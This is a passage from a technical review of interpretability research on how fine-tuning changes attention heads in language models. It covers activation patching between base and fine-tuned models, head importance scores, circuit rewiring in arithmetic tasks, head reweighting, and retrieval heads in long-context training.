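The successful swap shows that the gain passes through the value fetchers, but these heads may not have improved themselves, because the gain could originate earlier. The value fetchers come late in the computation, so their outputs in Goat include the benefit of all earlier changes. In the extreme case, copying Goat's whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer into Llama would always make Llama give the same answers as Goat, no matter where fine-tuning had made the difference.

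The results for the position transmitters suggest that at least part of the value fetchers' improvement comes from earlier layers. In that experiment, Llama's value fetchers kept their original weights but performed better when they received position information from the fine-tuned model. The transmitters' improvement could in turn come from even earlier layers.

To find whether a change comes from a head's weights or its input, a researcher can run the head with all four combinations of base and post-trained weights and inputs. In the off-diagonal cells of the table below, the base head processes the post-trained model's residual stream, and the post-trained head processes the base model's. The researcher then inserts each of the four outputs into the base model and measures the logit difference. The numbers in the table are invented.

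| Head's weights | Base model's input | Post-trained model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Post-trained | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Ordinary CMAP compares only 1.0 with 3.0 and finds a gain of 2.0. The new input adds 1.6 with the old weights, and the new weights add 0.2 with the old input. The remaining 0.2 requires both. The head's output improved greatly, but mostly because its input from earlier components was better.

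Researchers should also insert the same four outputs into the post-trained model. If inserting the old output removes the accuracy gain, the post-trained model relies on this head. If accuracy stays high, the model can reach the answer without the head's new output, which is then sufficient for the improvement but not necessary. Prakash and colleagues report the exchange in only one direction, from the fine-tuned models into Llama.

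### What separate swaps have found

Gupta and colleagues applied several of these swaps to heads that make a model follow a wrong hint in a multiple-choice question. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the aligned model barely changed how often it followed the hint, so whatever alignment had changed was not mainly in those weights.

They also exchanged attention patterns between the last two training stages of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the checkpoints after preference training and after reinforcement learning. They exchanged only the patterns in the six layers just below the heads that attend to the hinted option. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, this moved each checkpoint's sensitivity to the hint 61–73% of the way to the other's. They repeated the exchange with 20 random sets of six layers, excluding all layers already linked to the behaviour,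 and no set in either model moved the sensitivity by as much as 30%. Making the later heads attend more or less to the hint had much less effect. It produced no change in the expected direction in Tulu and less than half of the difference between checkpoints in OLMo. Comparing only those heads before and after training would have missed most of the cause.

Exchanging queries, keys and values separately showed how much each contributed to the difference. In OLMo, the queries alone accounted for 54–57% of it. In Tulu, the queries had the largest effect, but the shares for queries, keys and values all lay between 33% and 50%.

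In instruction following, too, the heads whose outputs improve are often not the ones with the important weight changes. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on tasks such as writing an answer entirely in capital letters. The study copied either a component's activation or its weights from the tuned model into the base model, then measured how far an internal vector moved towards the direction associated with the instruction. Activation patching identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mostly MLP neurons in early layers.

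Ablating a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply lowered performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads collect and pass on a signal that earlier neurons produce. However, the method may understate the role of heads, because it copies all of each neuron's weights but only the query and output matrices of each head. It leaves out the key and value matrices because heads in the same group often share them, so it would miss the effect of a change to a head's value matrix.

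The upstream explanation does not hold for every kind of training. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) ran each model's whole block of late layers on both models' earlier states, as in the table for a single head. At the first token where the models disagreed, Zhou measured the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's choice.

| Fine-tuned models | Effect of new late layers on the base model's state | Effect on the fine-tuned model's state | Difference |
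|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2's late layers worked just as well on input from a base model without the mathematics training. The instruction-tuned models' late layers lost more than two thirds of their effect without their own earlier layers.

Zhou also trained pairs of models on identical answers. The prompts differed only in whether they used ordinary words or made-up codes to request the answer's format. The late layers depended more on the earlier ones in the models trained with codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models can thus learn the same answers but divide the computation differently between early and late layers. Neither result settles the question for Goat, which was also trained on arithmetic but was tested on the box task.

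Exchanges in both directions can also show whether the exchanged activations carry a learned behaviour or the behaviour needs the fine-tuned weights. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the stored keys and values of earlier tokens between base models and LoRA fine-tunes, for all layers at once. They tested twelve behaviours in three models. Habits such as answering in German usually appeared in the base model when it received the fine-tuned model's keys and values, and mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it received the base model's. Skills such as extracting records or parsing sentences generally did not transfer. They required the changed weights to be active while the model wrote its answer.

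If the score drops after such an exchange, researchers need to check the generated text. When Loos and Eberle replaced the keys and values of all tokens in the models trained to parse sentences, 17–41% of the answers collapsed into repetition. The low score on those answers reflects general damage as well as any loss of the learned skill. They also found that models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on the stored keys and values, so the results for LoRA may not carry over to them.

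### Enhancement, wrappers and new roles

Work on small, controlled models supports the view that old mechanisms survive fine-tuning, and suggests another way fine-tuning can use them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023) trained models mainly to count one letter, such as "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". Some of the fine-tuning data always had one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. The researchers call such a small addition to an old capability a wrapper.

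Several tests showed that the old capability was still there. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count "a", and a simple classifier could still recover the old count from the residual stream. In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained small models to stop writing stories with a plot twist and then trained them to write twists again. Before this last stage, one such model and a control that had never seen twists both wrote them in 12% of stories. After 30 training steps, the first model wrote them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%.

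In the box task, fine-tuning appears to enhance the old heads, so that they do the same job better. With a wrapper, by contrast, a head's weights, attention and output can all stay the same while later components use its output to answer a different question. Exchanging that head's output between the models would make no difference in either direction, but exchanging later layers would reveal the change.

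Jain and colleagues also compiled a counting program directly into a transformer, so that its attention map was easy to interpret. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the model still attended to the old letter. The attention pattern changed only with a larger learning rate and data that offered no shortcut. Old mechanisms may therefore survive only when the learning rate is small and the data still makes them useful.

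Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) report the closest replication in a pretrained language model in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John and searched for the circuit again after up to 100 passes through the data. After three passes, the new circuit had a logit difference of 11.5, and newly added components contributed 2.2 of it (19%). After 100 passes, the logit difference was 26.7 and the new components' share had fallen to under 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came through the original heads. Copying the fine-tuned model's attention patterns into the original model also made these heads more effective.

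But at least one head changed its normal behaviour. Head 10 in layer 10 was a backup for the name movers. After three passes it copied the right name even in ordinary runs, and its direct contribution to the logits rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Whether this counts as a new role depends partly on the definition, because the model already had the function in reserve. But it shows that strengthening a circuit can change what a single head does.

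When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended in random names, the name movers lost their ability to copy the right name. The researchers traced this loss to the S-inhibition heads upstream, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

There is some evidence that connections change more than the heads themselves. Across three mathematical tasks, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that a circuit's edges changed at two to three times the rate of its nodes. Part of this could be noise, since edges tend to be less stable than heads even when the model stays the same. Park and colleagues claim that new heads do emerge during reasoning training, so the results on entity tracking and name copying don't establish a general rule.

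### Choosing the test

The box task shows that a head's importance and function need separate tests. Removing all the value fetchers lowers accuracy from 0.66 to 0.19 in Llama, from 0.82 to 0.41 in Goat, and from 0.82 to 0.51 in FLoat. By this measure, value fetchers matter less after arithmetic training, even though the researchers removed more of them from Goat and FLoat. Yet copying the fine-tuned models' value fetcher outputs into Llama is enough to give it the whole improvement. Removal probably does less damage after training because more heads outside the group can do the same job.

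In the decision table, a head's function counts as unchanged if swapping its output between prompts changes the answer in the same way in both models. If a single head has too little effect, the researcher can swap the outputs of a group of heads, once with that head included and once without it. All these tests need the same prompts in both models and random heads from the same layers as a control.

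| Importance after training | Function | Possible explanation | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Same | The head improved, received better input or lost a backup | Combine each model's input with each model's weights, and insert the outputs into both models. If none of them changes the answer much, compare the head's direct effect to check for a lost backup. |
| Up | Different | The head took on a job that this task needs | Swap outputs between prompts for both the old and the new kind of information. The new target should appear only in the post-trained model. |
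| Down | Same | Other heads now share the job | Ablate the head together with the suspected substitutes. The joint loss should be much larger than the sum of the separate losses. |
| Down | Different | The head now serves another task | Repeat the prompt swaps and ablation on that other task. |
| Unchanged | Same | The head kept its job, or later layers now use its output differently | Exchange the head's output between models, then the later layers. A change only in the second case points to a wrapper. |
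| Unchanged | Different | The head carries new information that is equally useful | Swap outputs between prompts that differ only in the old or only in the new information, such as a box's label or its contents. |

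## Supervised fine-tuning on tasks and instructions

On the box task, fine-tuning mostly strengthened heads that Llama-7B already used, but the base model could do that task fairly well. Other researchers have compared heads before and after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and instructions, including tasks that the base model mostly gets wrong. Most of these comparisons score all heads at once and test few of them individually.

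### Importance spreads over more heads

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B on seven tasks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, Code Search Net contains Python code, and SGSM requires short programs that solve school mathematics problems. ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande test science knowledge and common sense. The researchers scored every head with their gradient formula before and after training, then measured how unevenly the scores were distributed.

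| Model | Gini coefficient | Coefficient of variation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1.19 → 0.71 | 95 → 40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 → 0.38 | 1.71 → 1.23 | 241 → 131 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.38 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 51 → 24 |

All three measures fell in every model, so importance became less concentrated. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning raises activation levels across the heads, although a few heads still dominate. The table supports neither claim well. Concentration would also fall if only the leading heads lost importance. The coefficient of variation $c$ also limits how much importance a few heads can have. A fraction $p$ of the heads holds at most this share of the total:

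$$p+c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The top ten of Llama3-8B's 1,024 heads held at most 13% of the total before fine-tuning and at most 8% afterwards. That is more than the roughly 1% they would hold if all heads had equal shares, but too little to dominate.

Learning the answer format may explain part of the fall. A base model that doesn't know how an answer should begin has a high loss on the first few tokens, and the heads that affect those tokens get high scores. A little training removes this difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found that the scores changed fastest in the first steps of training. They explain this as the model quickly adapting to the task, but it is also consistent with the model learning the format. Scoring the base model with a few worked examples in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

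Zhao and colleagues also correlated the patterns of different tasks with one another. After fine-tuning, the correlations were lower, and the tasks formed two groups, one for mathematics and code and one for reasoning about text. The researchers infer that the patterns became more task-specific.

The lower correlations alone are weak evidence for this. When importance is more even across heads, the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more. If noise contributed 0.1 to the squared coefficient of variation both before and after training, two tasks that use the heads in exactly the same way would correlate at 0.93 before fine-tuning and 0.80 afterwards, using Llama3-8B's values. Separate training runs for each task could lower the correlations further. The grouping is better evidence, because noise would not separate mathematics and code from text.

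### Whether complex tasks combine the changes from simpler ones

SGSM requires both mathematics and programming. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the changes in head scores on such a task are a weighted sum of the changes on simpler tasks:

$$\Delta I_{\text{complex}}=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Delta I_i+\varepsilon$$

Each $\Delta I$ lists the changes for all heads, and least squares finds the weights $\alpha_i$. In the first experiment, the best fit used the changes on GSM8K and Code Search Net to explain 97% of the variance across heads in the changes on SGSM ($R^2 = 0.97$). A second experiment used instructions labelled by the skills they require. Its best fit used the changes from logical-reasoning and programming instructions to model the changes from instructions that need both skills ($R^2 = 0.95$).

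A change common to all tasks could produce fits this close. If the changes on any two tasks have a correlation of $\rho$, two tasks fit a third with

$$R^2=\frac{2\rho^2}{1+\rho}$$

which is 0.97 when $\rho$ is 0.98. A few heads are enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose ten of 1,024 heads lose 1.0 in importance whatever the task, and every head also changes by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.014. Any two tasks then correlate at 0.98, although the changes in the other 1,014 heads have nothing in common. Something like this may have happened, because the fall in kurtosis suggests that a few outlying heads became less extreme in all three models.

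If the whole change were common to all tasks, however, every pair of tasks would fit SGSM about equally well. The expected pairs fit best, so part of the change is probably task-specific, but the 0.97 doesn't show how large that part is or whether the model combined two skills. SGSM shares program code with Code Search Net and school-level word problems with GSM8K, so similar text could lead to similar changes. A stricter test would subtract the average change on unrelated tasks from each task's change and repeat the fit, with and without the heads that changed most.

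### Choosing training data by head scores

Zhao and colleagues used the idea to select training data for MathBench, a set of school mathematics questions in Chinese. They used 100 questions for training and 258 for testing. The regression gave the largest weights to GSM8K, which is in English, and RefGPT, a collection of facts in Chinese. They mixed these two datasets in proportion to their weights and trained each model on the mixture, then on the 100 MathBench questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

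| Training before the 100 MathBench questions | Llama-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Random mixtures of GSM8K and RefGPT, average of five | 33.8 | 34.5 | 51.2 |
| Mixture set by the regression | 36.8 | 40.7 | 55.0 |

The random mixtures contain the same two datasets, so comparing the last two rows tests the proportions, not the choice of datasets. The regression's lead of three to six points equals 8 to 16 test questions. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the lead in any one model could be due to chance, although it appears in all three.

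In a second test, the researchers selected individual questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The target subjects were mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. For each target, they chose the questions from the other subjects whose head scores correlated most with those of a small sample from the target. Training on 100 to 500 of these questions gave accuracies 1.2 to 4.4 points higher than training on the same number of random ones.

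This result is consistent across models and sample sizes, but questions with similar head scores probably also have similar wording and content. A comparison with questions selected by text similarity would show whether the head scores add anything. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine in detail how individual heads' activation levels affect performance, so their results don't show what any particular head does.

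### The same heads with different connections

Fine-tuning can change which parts of the model use a head's output without changing the head's overall importance, so a single score per head would miss the change. For example, a head that copies the first number of a sum might at first mainly affect a late head that repeats numbers, but after training mainly affect an MLP layer that helps add them.

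*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* looked for such changes in Pythia-1.4B, using five kinds of arithmetic task that the base model does badly. Fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA raised accuracy from 18.3% to 80.5% on sums and differences of numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing a number sequence. The study ran EAP-IG on the base model and ten checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges for each. It concludes that fine-tuning mainly reorganises the connections between components, since edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes (heads and MLP layers).

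The study's counting method makes this result likely even without much rewiring. Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000 possible edges between some 400 components. Keeping 5% leaves about 11,600 edges, an average of 28 per component. A head with 28 edges can replace half of them and still count as an unchanged node. The change rate also sums the differences between successive checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and returns counts twice, although the first and last circuits both contain it.

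An edge can also enter the circuit even if neither of the heads it connects has changed. Suppose head A's output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts by (1, 0), and the gradient at head B's input is (0.2, 0). The edge from A to B then scores 0.2. If training makes a later layer twice as sensitive to B's output, the gradient becomes (0.4, 0) and the score rises to 0.4, which puts the edge above a threshold of 0.3 and adds it to the circuit.

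The study's comparison of training methods suggests that rescaling alone may change many edges. One method, IA3, multiplies keys, values and activations inside the MLP layers by learned factors. It changed fewer nodes and edges than LoRA, but the edges still changed more than the nodes. Full fine-tuning and tests on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B showed the same pattern. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on LoRA or on one model, but all these comparisons count changes in the same way.

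A noise floor would make the size of the edge changes easier to judge. The study altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts and compared the resulting circuits with the original one, showing that circuits in the base and fine-tuned models are more stable than those in a randomly initialised model. Comparing these figures with the edge changes during training would show how many of those changes exceed ordinary variation between prompts.

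The base model's circuits reproduced at least 77.5% of the full model's performance on the main tasks, by the study's measure. But the base model gives mostly wrong answers, so a faithful circuit shows how it produces wrong answers, not an arithmetic method that fine-tuning later improved.

### Which layers change

Most new nodes in the arithmetic circuits appeared in middle and later layers. The edges added and removed for addition and subtraction were mostly in the middle layers, while the circuits for the other tasks used later layers more. The earliest layers changed little on any task.

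Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about the middle layers. In supervised fine-tuning of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they found that the middle layers were stable and the final layers were highly sensitive. The two results are compatible because the arithmetic study counts connections that cross an importance threshold, whereas Zhao, Chen and colleagues apply information-theoretic, geometric and optimisation measures to whole layers. A middle layer's internal vectors can stay much the same while later layers come to depend on different parts of them.

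The arithmetic study also tested whether knowing which layers changed helps with training. It gave the five layers with the most edge changes a LoRA rank of 32 and all others a rank of 8. For comparison, a control run gave the higher rank to five random layers instead. Average accuracy over the five tasks was 92.6% with the selected layers and 88.6% with the random ones, each based on five seeds. Ordinary LoRA at rank 16, which trains slightly more parameters, reached 89.2%.

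More than half of the lead over random layers comes from the sequence task. On that task, the selected layers also trained at twice the learning rate of the others, and the paper doesn't state whether the random layers did too. Even if the choice of layers explains the whole lead, picking the middle layers might work equally well without any circuit analysis. The test also selects whole layers, so it gives little evidence about individual heads.

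The study also examined combined skills, using two-step problems such as (43 − 7) × 21. It merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division. Of the merged circuit's top 1,000 edges, 470 were also among the top 1,000 for the two-step problems. The circuits for the two simpler tasks shared 357 edges, so many of the 470 may be used for arithmetic in general.

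The corrupted prompts weaken this evidence further. In the paper's examples, they change only the last number, for instance from 21 to 88. The subtraction is the same in both prompts, so the scores mostly reflect how the model handles the second step. A large overlap with the multiplication circuit alone would produce the result. Changing a number inside the brackets would test whether the subtraction circuit also contributes.

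### Heads inherited from pretraining

Training a second model from scratch on the fine-tuning data can show what pretraining contributed. Lin (2024) did this in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, using GPT-2 with 12 layers of 12 heads and a decision-making task from neuroscience experiments. Each prompt gives a cue, "motion" or "colour", and numbers for the strength of each kind of evidence. The model has to choose left or right using only the cued evidence. The model trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples to match the fine-tuned one.

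Lin then zeroed each head in turn. Removing a head in a later layer reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy most. In the model trained from scratch, accuracy dropped drastically only when Lin removed first-layer heads. Those heads attended to the numbers in the prompt, while the important heads in the fine-tuned model had no obvious task-specific pattern. Lin suggests that the fine-tuned model's important heads handle general language processing and developed mostly during pretraining. The same heads mattered across models fine-tuned with different settings, which makes a chance result less likely.

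The two models started from different weights, so their layers can be compared, but heads with the same index can't. The comparison also doesn't show that the later heads became more important during fine-tuning, because showing this would require a score for the pretrained model on a task it can do. Testing whether the same heads matter for ordinary text in the pretrained GPT-2 would check Lin's explanation more directly.

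Zero ablation also makes the results uncertain because Lin counts every answer other than the correct choice as an error, including answers that name neither side. Removing a general language head might stop the model from writing a valid answer even if it still weighs the evidence correctly. In the model trained from scratch, several later heads might share the decision, so that removing one has little effect. The study covers one task in a small model, and Lin describes much of the evidence as qualitative.

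Zhou, Yu and colleagues found in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) that models fine-tuned from the same base tend to share heads that are important for refusing harmful requests.

### Two heads that moved in opposite directions

Few studies of instruction tuning follow single heads in detail. An independent researcher posted one small, exploratory example on an online forum. The researcher prompted Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version to rephrase the adjective in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", then measured the logit of "swift" minus the logit of "quick" for the word after "The". The difference was −1.02 in the base model, where "quick" had the higher logit, and 7.37 in the instruct model.

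Two heads in layer 30, the second-to-last layer, changed how much they attended to "quick" from the final position:

| Head | Apparent effect | Attention in the base model | Attention in the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | lowers the logit of "quick" | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 29 | raises the logits of "quick" and its synonyms | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Both changes would make repetition less likely. Head 31's direct contribution to the logit difference also rose from 2.13 to 5.7. This looks like a stronger version of an existing role, similar to the enhancement Prakash and colleagues describe for entity tracking.

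The changes in the two heads may have a single cause. In this model, heads 28 to 31 of each layer share one key head and one value head. A single change to the shared keys could increase one head's attention to "quick" and reduce the other's, because the heads have different queries. A change in an earlier layer could have the same effect. Replacing the queries and keys separately with those from the other model would help find the cause.

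Copying head 31's output from the instruct model into the base model closed about 20% of the gap in the logit difference, and no other single head closed more than 6%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on other heads, MLP layers or a combination of changes. The analysis used only one sentence structure, in plain text without the chat template, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis about these two heads.

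### How far rescaling heads can go

Ordinary fine-tuning can change what a head does as well as how strongly it acts. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, train only the strength. Their method, AHR, freezes the whole model and learns one number $\beta_h$ for each head:

$$x'=x+\sum_h(1+\beta_h)\,o_h$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream before the attention layer and $o_h$ is the head's output. Each $\beta_h$ starts at zero. A value of 0.5 makes the head's output 50% larger, and a value of −1 removes it. A penalty on large values discourages unnecessary changes.

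For a given input, the head keeps the same attention pattern and writes along the same line, so its own function stays the same. A value below −1 would be an exception, because it reverses the output and could make the head suppress a word it used to promote. Attention patterns in later layers can still shift because the inputs to those layers change.

The factor $1+\beta_h$ works like Michel and colleagues' gate, so at the start of training the gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta_h$ is the signed version of their gradient-based importance score. Training therefore initially raises $\beta_h$ for heads that seem to help and lowers it for heads that seem to harm. The final values are not importance scores, however, because a head that the model needs may already have the right strength.

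Oikarinen and colleagues tested AHR on six text-classification tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting phishing web addresses. They used 10 to 100 labelled examples and averaged over ten random selections. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks and four models. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts its ranks during training.

| Method | Trained numbers in Qwen3-8B | 10 examples | 30 examples | 100 examples |
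|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHR | 1,152 | 74.95% | 79.83% | 82.68% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 479,232 | 68.27% | 77.32% | 83.05% |
| AdaLoRA | 958,608 | 71.22% | 77.47% | 82.70% |
| IA3 | 626,688 | 67.88% | 77.83% | 81.27% |

AHR's advantage is largest with ten examples and disappears at around 100. From about 300 examples, the other methods do better. Methods with many parameters can overfit when trained on very few examples, so AHR's early lead partly reflects their poor performance.

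To show more clearly how much rescaling achieves, the next table compares AHR with the original model, which sees the examples only in the prompt. The results are for ten examples, averaged over four tasks: sentiment, news topics, emotions and phishing.

| Model | Examples in the prompt only | AHR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 52.2% | 64.3% | +12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 74.2% | +3.5 |
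| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.2% | 79.0% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.8% | −1.2 |

Rescaling helped the two weaker models, but on average it did not help the two stronger ones, which may already use the relevant heads well when the prompt contains examples. With more data (100 examples), AHR beat prompting by about five points on emotions in both of the stronger models, but it matched prompting or did slightly worse on sentiment and news.

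The learned values also suggest which heads are useful for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-1B, heads 3 and 14 of layer 15 received large positive values on all four tasks. Oikarinen and colleagues then manually changed only these two heads. Removing them lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, which shows that the model uses them to learn from examples in the prompt. Doubling their output raised accuracy only to 71.7%.

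Most other heads with large values stood out on only one task. Head 11 in layer 14, for example, had a large increase only for phishing. On those prompts, it attended only to the word "Phishing", and on other tasks its attention had no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues think the head specialises in detecting phishing-related inputs. But it attended to that word whether the address was malicious or legitimate, so strengthening the head might just make the answer "Phishing" more likely in general. Comparing the head's output on the two kinds of address would help distinguish these explanations.

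The researchers suggest that AHR works better for simple outputs such as class labels than for tasks that need fine control over the text, especially if no head in the base model already does something relevant. This limit comes from what AHR scales rather than how few scaling factors it uses, since even fewer can be enough when they scale something the model has already learned.

*Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) first trained a rank-one LoRA, then froze the directions that each adapted matrix had learned to read and write, and replaced their strengths with one newly trained number per matrix. With these 196 numbers, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 88.7% accuracy on eight common-sense tasks, compared with 88.5% for the original LoRA, which had 2.5 million parameters. The frozen directions came from training on the same data, so the result doesn't imply that rescaling the base model's own heads would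 work as well.

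## Long-context training and retrieval heads

The gradient scores in the previous section rank heads by their effect on a loss, regardless of what the heads do. Researchers who study long-context models often focus instead on one function, which is to find the relevant words in a text and copy them into the answer. They score each head by how often it does this, then compare the scores before and after training.

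### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, based their score on needle-in-a-haystack tests. Each test hides a short answer, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question about it. When the model writes a token from the needle, a head counts as having copied it if the head's highest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, the retrieval score is

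$$S_h=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

In this invented example, the needle has five tokens and the model writes all of them correctly.

| Token the model writes | Where the head attends most | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| spare | "spare" in the needle | yes |
| key | "key" in the needle | yes |
| under | the first token of the prompt | no |
| blue | "blue" in the needle | yes |
| mat | "mat" in an unrelated passage | no |

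The head's score is 3/5, or 0.6. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

The score captures only part of a head's role, which is where it attends while the model copies. It doesn't measure importance, because later layers may not use the head's output. The score also depends on the model's answers. Suppose the base model writes only "spare key" before making a mistake, while the post-trained model writes all five tokens. The head's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 even if it would attend to the same places in both models. Feeding both models the correct answer and checking the head's attention at each token would remove this effect.

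A tiny shift in attention can also change the score, because only the highest weight counts. If a head's attention moves from 0.30 on the correct token and 0.31 on the first token to 0.31 and 0.30, the head is now counted as copying when it wasn't before.

The score can miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. The alternative score, in the form given by *DySCO* (2026), adds up the attention from the question's tokens $q$ to the document $d^*$ that contains the answer:

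$$\mathrm{QRScore}(h)=\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in d^*}a_{ij}$$

This score doesn't require generated text, so a model can't raise it just by answering better. But longer questions add more terms to the sum, so the comparison has to use the same questions for both models.

### The same heads in related models

Wu and colleagues found that only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1 in models from four families, while 45–73% scored zero. They also compared base models with their variants, including Llama-2-7B with a version trained on texts of up to 80,000 tokens, and Qwen1.5-14B with its chat version. The Pearson correlation between scores was above 0.8 for a base model and its variants, and below 0.1 for models from different families.

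The low figure is a useful control because even unrelated models could show some correlation if retrieval heads always sat in the same layers. A value below 0.1 suggests that shared layer position contributes little to the high correlations within families.

About half of the heads score zero, so a few strong heads largely determine the Pearson correlation. A correlation above 0.8 therefore means these heads mostly kept their scores, but weaker heads may have changed.

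To test importance, Wu and colleagues masked the heads with the highest scores. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test, while masking random heads did much less damage. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, masking retrieval heads also lowered F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. (F1 measures how well an answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1.)

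### Real and synthetic training data

Zhao, Yin and Durrett used the score to study why artificial training data often works less well than real data. They extended the context of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In their main experiments, they trained only the attention layers, using LoRA, on one of three tasks:

- MDQA asks a question that one paragraph among many answers.
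- MuSiQue requires three facts from different documents.
- SummHay Citation asks which two of ten documents support a statement.

In the synthetic versions of the two question-answering tasks, the facts to be found used either real names or four-character codes, and the surrounding text was either varied or a few repeated filler sentences. A purely symbolic version replaced all prose with dictionaries or lists of codes. The table shows the results for Llama-3 on MuSiQue, where a head counts if its retrieval score is above zero.

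| Training data | Heads that count | Share of the 129 real-data heads among them | F1 on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 129 | 100% | 0.45 |
| Real names, filler text | 112 | 66% | 0.41 |
| Real names, varied text | 94 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Codes, filler text | 74 | 47% | 0.34 |
| Purely symbolic | 100 | 67% | 0.32 |
| Real, but fewer kinds of fact | 55 | 41% | 0.32 |
| Codes, varied text | 67 | 45% | 0.29 |

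Without fine-tuning, Llama-3 scored 0.22. Models that shared more heads with the real-data model generally did better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between the third and fourth columns. The correlation was 1.00 for SummHay Citation but only 0.22 for MDQA.

These correlations include the real-data model, which shares all its heads with itself by definition. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are about 0.6 for MuSiQue and −0.12 for MDQA, while SummHay Citation stays at 1.00 with only five models. Cosine similarity to the real-data model's full table of scores tracked performance more closely, but models with the same similarity still differed widely in F1.

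The head counts also don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the test text, because the researchers scored the real-data model on real examples but each synthetic-data model on its own kind of synthetic examples. For MuSiQue, each score came from about 40 examples.

Training Mistral on synthetic data produced more scoring heads than training it on real data. On MuSiQue, the real-data model had 111 and the synthetic-data models had 126 to 178. On SummHay Citation, the real-data model had 91, while two of the synthetic-data models had almost 500 of a possible 1,024, enough to include many of the right heads by chance. Zhao, Yin and Durrett suggest that Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each head can read, may explain the larger numbers.

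Which heads score highly also depends on how retrieval is defined. In SummHay Citation, the model answers with document numbers, so a head could retrieve either the number or the passage that supports the statement. The researchers scored heads separately for each. In Llama-3, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, compared with 0.84 between the retrieval scores for MDQA and MuSiQue. Heads that attended to the supporting passage were mostly in the middle layers, which is consistent with an intermediate step before the model writes the number.

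### Copying the shared heads between models

If synthetic data trains the right heads but less well, better outputs from those heads should improve the model's performance. Zhao, Yin and Durrett tested this with cross-model activation patching, copying head outputs from the real-data model into a synthetic-data model on the same prompt. They compared equal numbers of heads that scored in both models, heads that scored only in the real-data model, and random heads. The table shows F1 for some of the Llama-3 results.

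| Task and training data | Unpatched | Shared heads | Heads only in the real-data model | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA, purely symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| MDQA, codes, filler text | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| MDQA, real names, filler text | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue, real names, varied text | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| MuSiQue, codes, varied text | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
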